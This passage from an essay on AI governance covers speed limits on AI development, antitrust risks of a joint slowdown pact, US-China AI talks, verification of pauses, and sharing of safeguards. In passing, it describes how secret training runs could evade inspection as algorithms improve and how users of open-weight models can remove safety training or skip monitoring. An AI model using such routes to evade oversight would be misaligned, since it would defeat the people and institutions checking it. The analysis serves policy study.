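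A gradual speed limit handles the overhang better than a pause does, but it doesn't prevent one. Under the earlier limit of 50% growth a year, the largest permitted run in year 6 is 1,139 units, while the available hardware could support 6,400. If the regulator abolished the limit then, companies could immediately make their largest runs more than five times bigger. She could instead let runs triple every year while hardware keeps doubling, and companies would use up the backlog in just over four years. Researchers would also have a new model to study at every stage.

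Regulators could follow a pause with a speed limit. They could also limit data centre construction, as Senator Sanders's bill would, so that less hardware builds up, though ideas would still accumulate.

### Agreement between companies

The leading companies could agree to slow down together, as Amodei's plan proposes, but they would risk breaking American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to develop products more slowly looks like an agreement to restrict output.

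A court could treat such a pact in two ways, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. If the court considered the pact a bare agreement to restrict output, it would be automatically illegal ("illegal per se"), and even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction belonged to a legitimate joint project, the court would apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Joint safety research would be much safer in court than a promise to slow down together because each company would set its own timetable, but then no company would be committed to slowing down.

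The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument for limiting competition before. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cite, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous construction.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the September proposals, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their evidence is the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The suit may well fail, since companies can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. But it gives their lawyers a reason to object to any firmer commitment.

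AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* that a few powerful laboratories from one country would decide how fast the technology advances.

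Current and former officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cybersecurity threats. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, that statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still unresolved in mid-November, over whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation.

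A law that limits every company would avoid the problem, because firms that obey the same rule haven't made a deal with each other. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The article argues that such rules would crush small companies. A limit on only the largest training runs would spare most of them, though. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by Tam, a lawyer.

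### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Even an American law slowing AI would gain only as much time as the US lead over China, unless China slowed down too. The two governments have begun to talk, but they haven't agreed to any slowdown.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which make nearly identical promises to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open the channel. The White House version uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese version has "AI".

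On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

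Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

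Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Negotiators still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The leaders expect to meet again in December.

Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from easier to harder. Joint standards for testing are second, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves is third, and a full pause is last. He argues in the AP article that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

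His argument works if both countries slow down by the same proportion. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, and China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level. If only the United States halves its speed, China catches up with it in 14 months. An equal cut therefore preserves the American lead, which makes it attractive to Washington but harder for Beijing to accept.

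The chip restrictions may lengthen the American lead over China and give American companies more room to slow down safely. But they also give China less reason to trust an American proposal for a joint limit. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told AP that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

### Checking that others have stopped

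Neither government would slow down for long without a way to check that the other had slowed too. Favaro and Clark explain that checking would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips have many ordinary uses. They add that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

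The biggest data centres are hard to hide from inspectors because large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Splitting a run between several sites makes it harder to detect but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Governments could track the chips from the factory and check what the largest sites are doing.

But the task gets harder every year, as Carlsmith's worry about algorithms implies. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer needs a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. After three years, a secret cluster could match today's largest training run with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, it would need one thirty-sixth after two years. A treaty with a fixed threshold would then miss a growing number of dangerous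 runs, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

This limit applies only if the secret developers have the best algorithms. A slowdown that also reduced the publication of new methods, or stopped spies from stealing them, could last longer. But algorithms are much harder to inspect than buildings, and a government that opened its laboratories to foreign inspectors might reveal the secrets it was trying to protect.

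Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, though they note that such arrangements took decades to build. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. But verification may not be enough to keep an agreement in force, since the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty.

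Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so and everyone could verify it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted by Outlook Business, thinks the company wants people to discuss an option it doesn't plan to take. Nobody can test this yet, because no means of verification exists. Research on verification would be useful even to someone who shares Marcus's suspicion, because if it succeeded, the company would lose that excuse for not slowing down.

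### When safeguards spread to rivals

These limits all concern the date when dangerous AI first exists. Even if a slowdown hardly changes that date, it can make the AI less dangerous. The leader could spend its four months developing a safeguard and then give it to everyone else.

Suppose five companies each build a system with a 20% chance of being harmful, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one system is harmful is 67%. The leader uses a four-month lead to study its finished system. If risk falls at the rate in Bostrom's scenario for the first months with a new system, this cuts that system's chance of being harmful to about 13%. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the chance of at least one harmful system falls only to 65%. If the other four companies adopt the methods and get the same benefit, it falls to 51%. Real systems have many flaws in common, so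 the exact figures would differ, but most of the benefit comes from sharing the methods.

Some safeguards protect people even if rivals don't cooperate. Once a hospital has repaired a flaw in its software, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it, whichever company's model they have.

Other safeguards work only if the followers choose to use them. A company in a hurry may not want to use computing power on monitoring like OpenAI's. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safety training or run it without monitoring. A California liability law can't make a developer in China pay unless that developer does business or has property within reach of American courts.

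Agreeing to share safeguards is also easier than agreeing to limit the speed of AI development. American competition law already allows companies to exchange technical information about threats, and Bessent expects China and the United States to exchange methods of testing. A company that slows down alone can do more good by publishing what it learns than by extending its slowdown by a few months.
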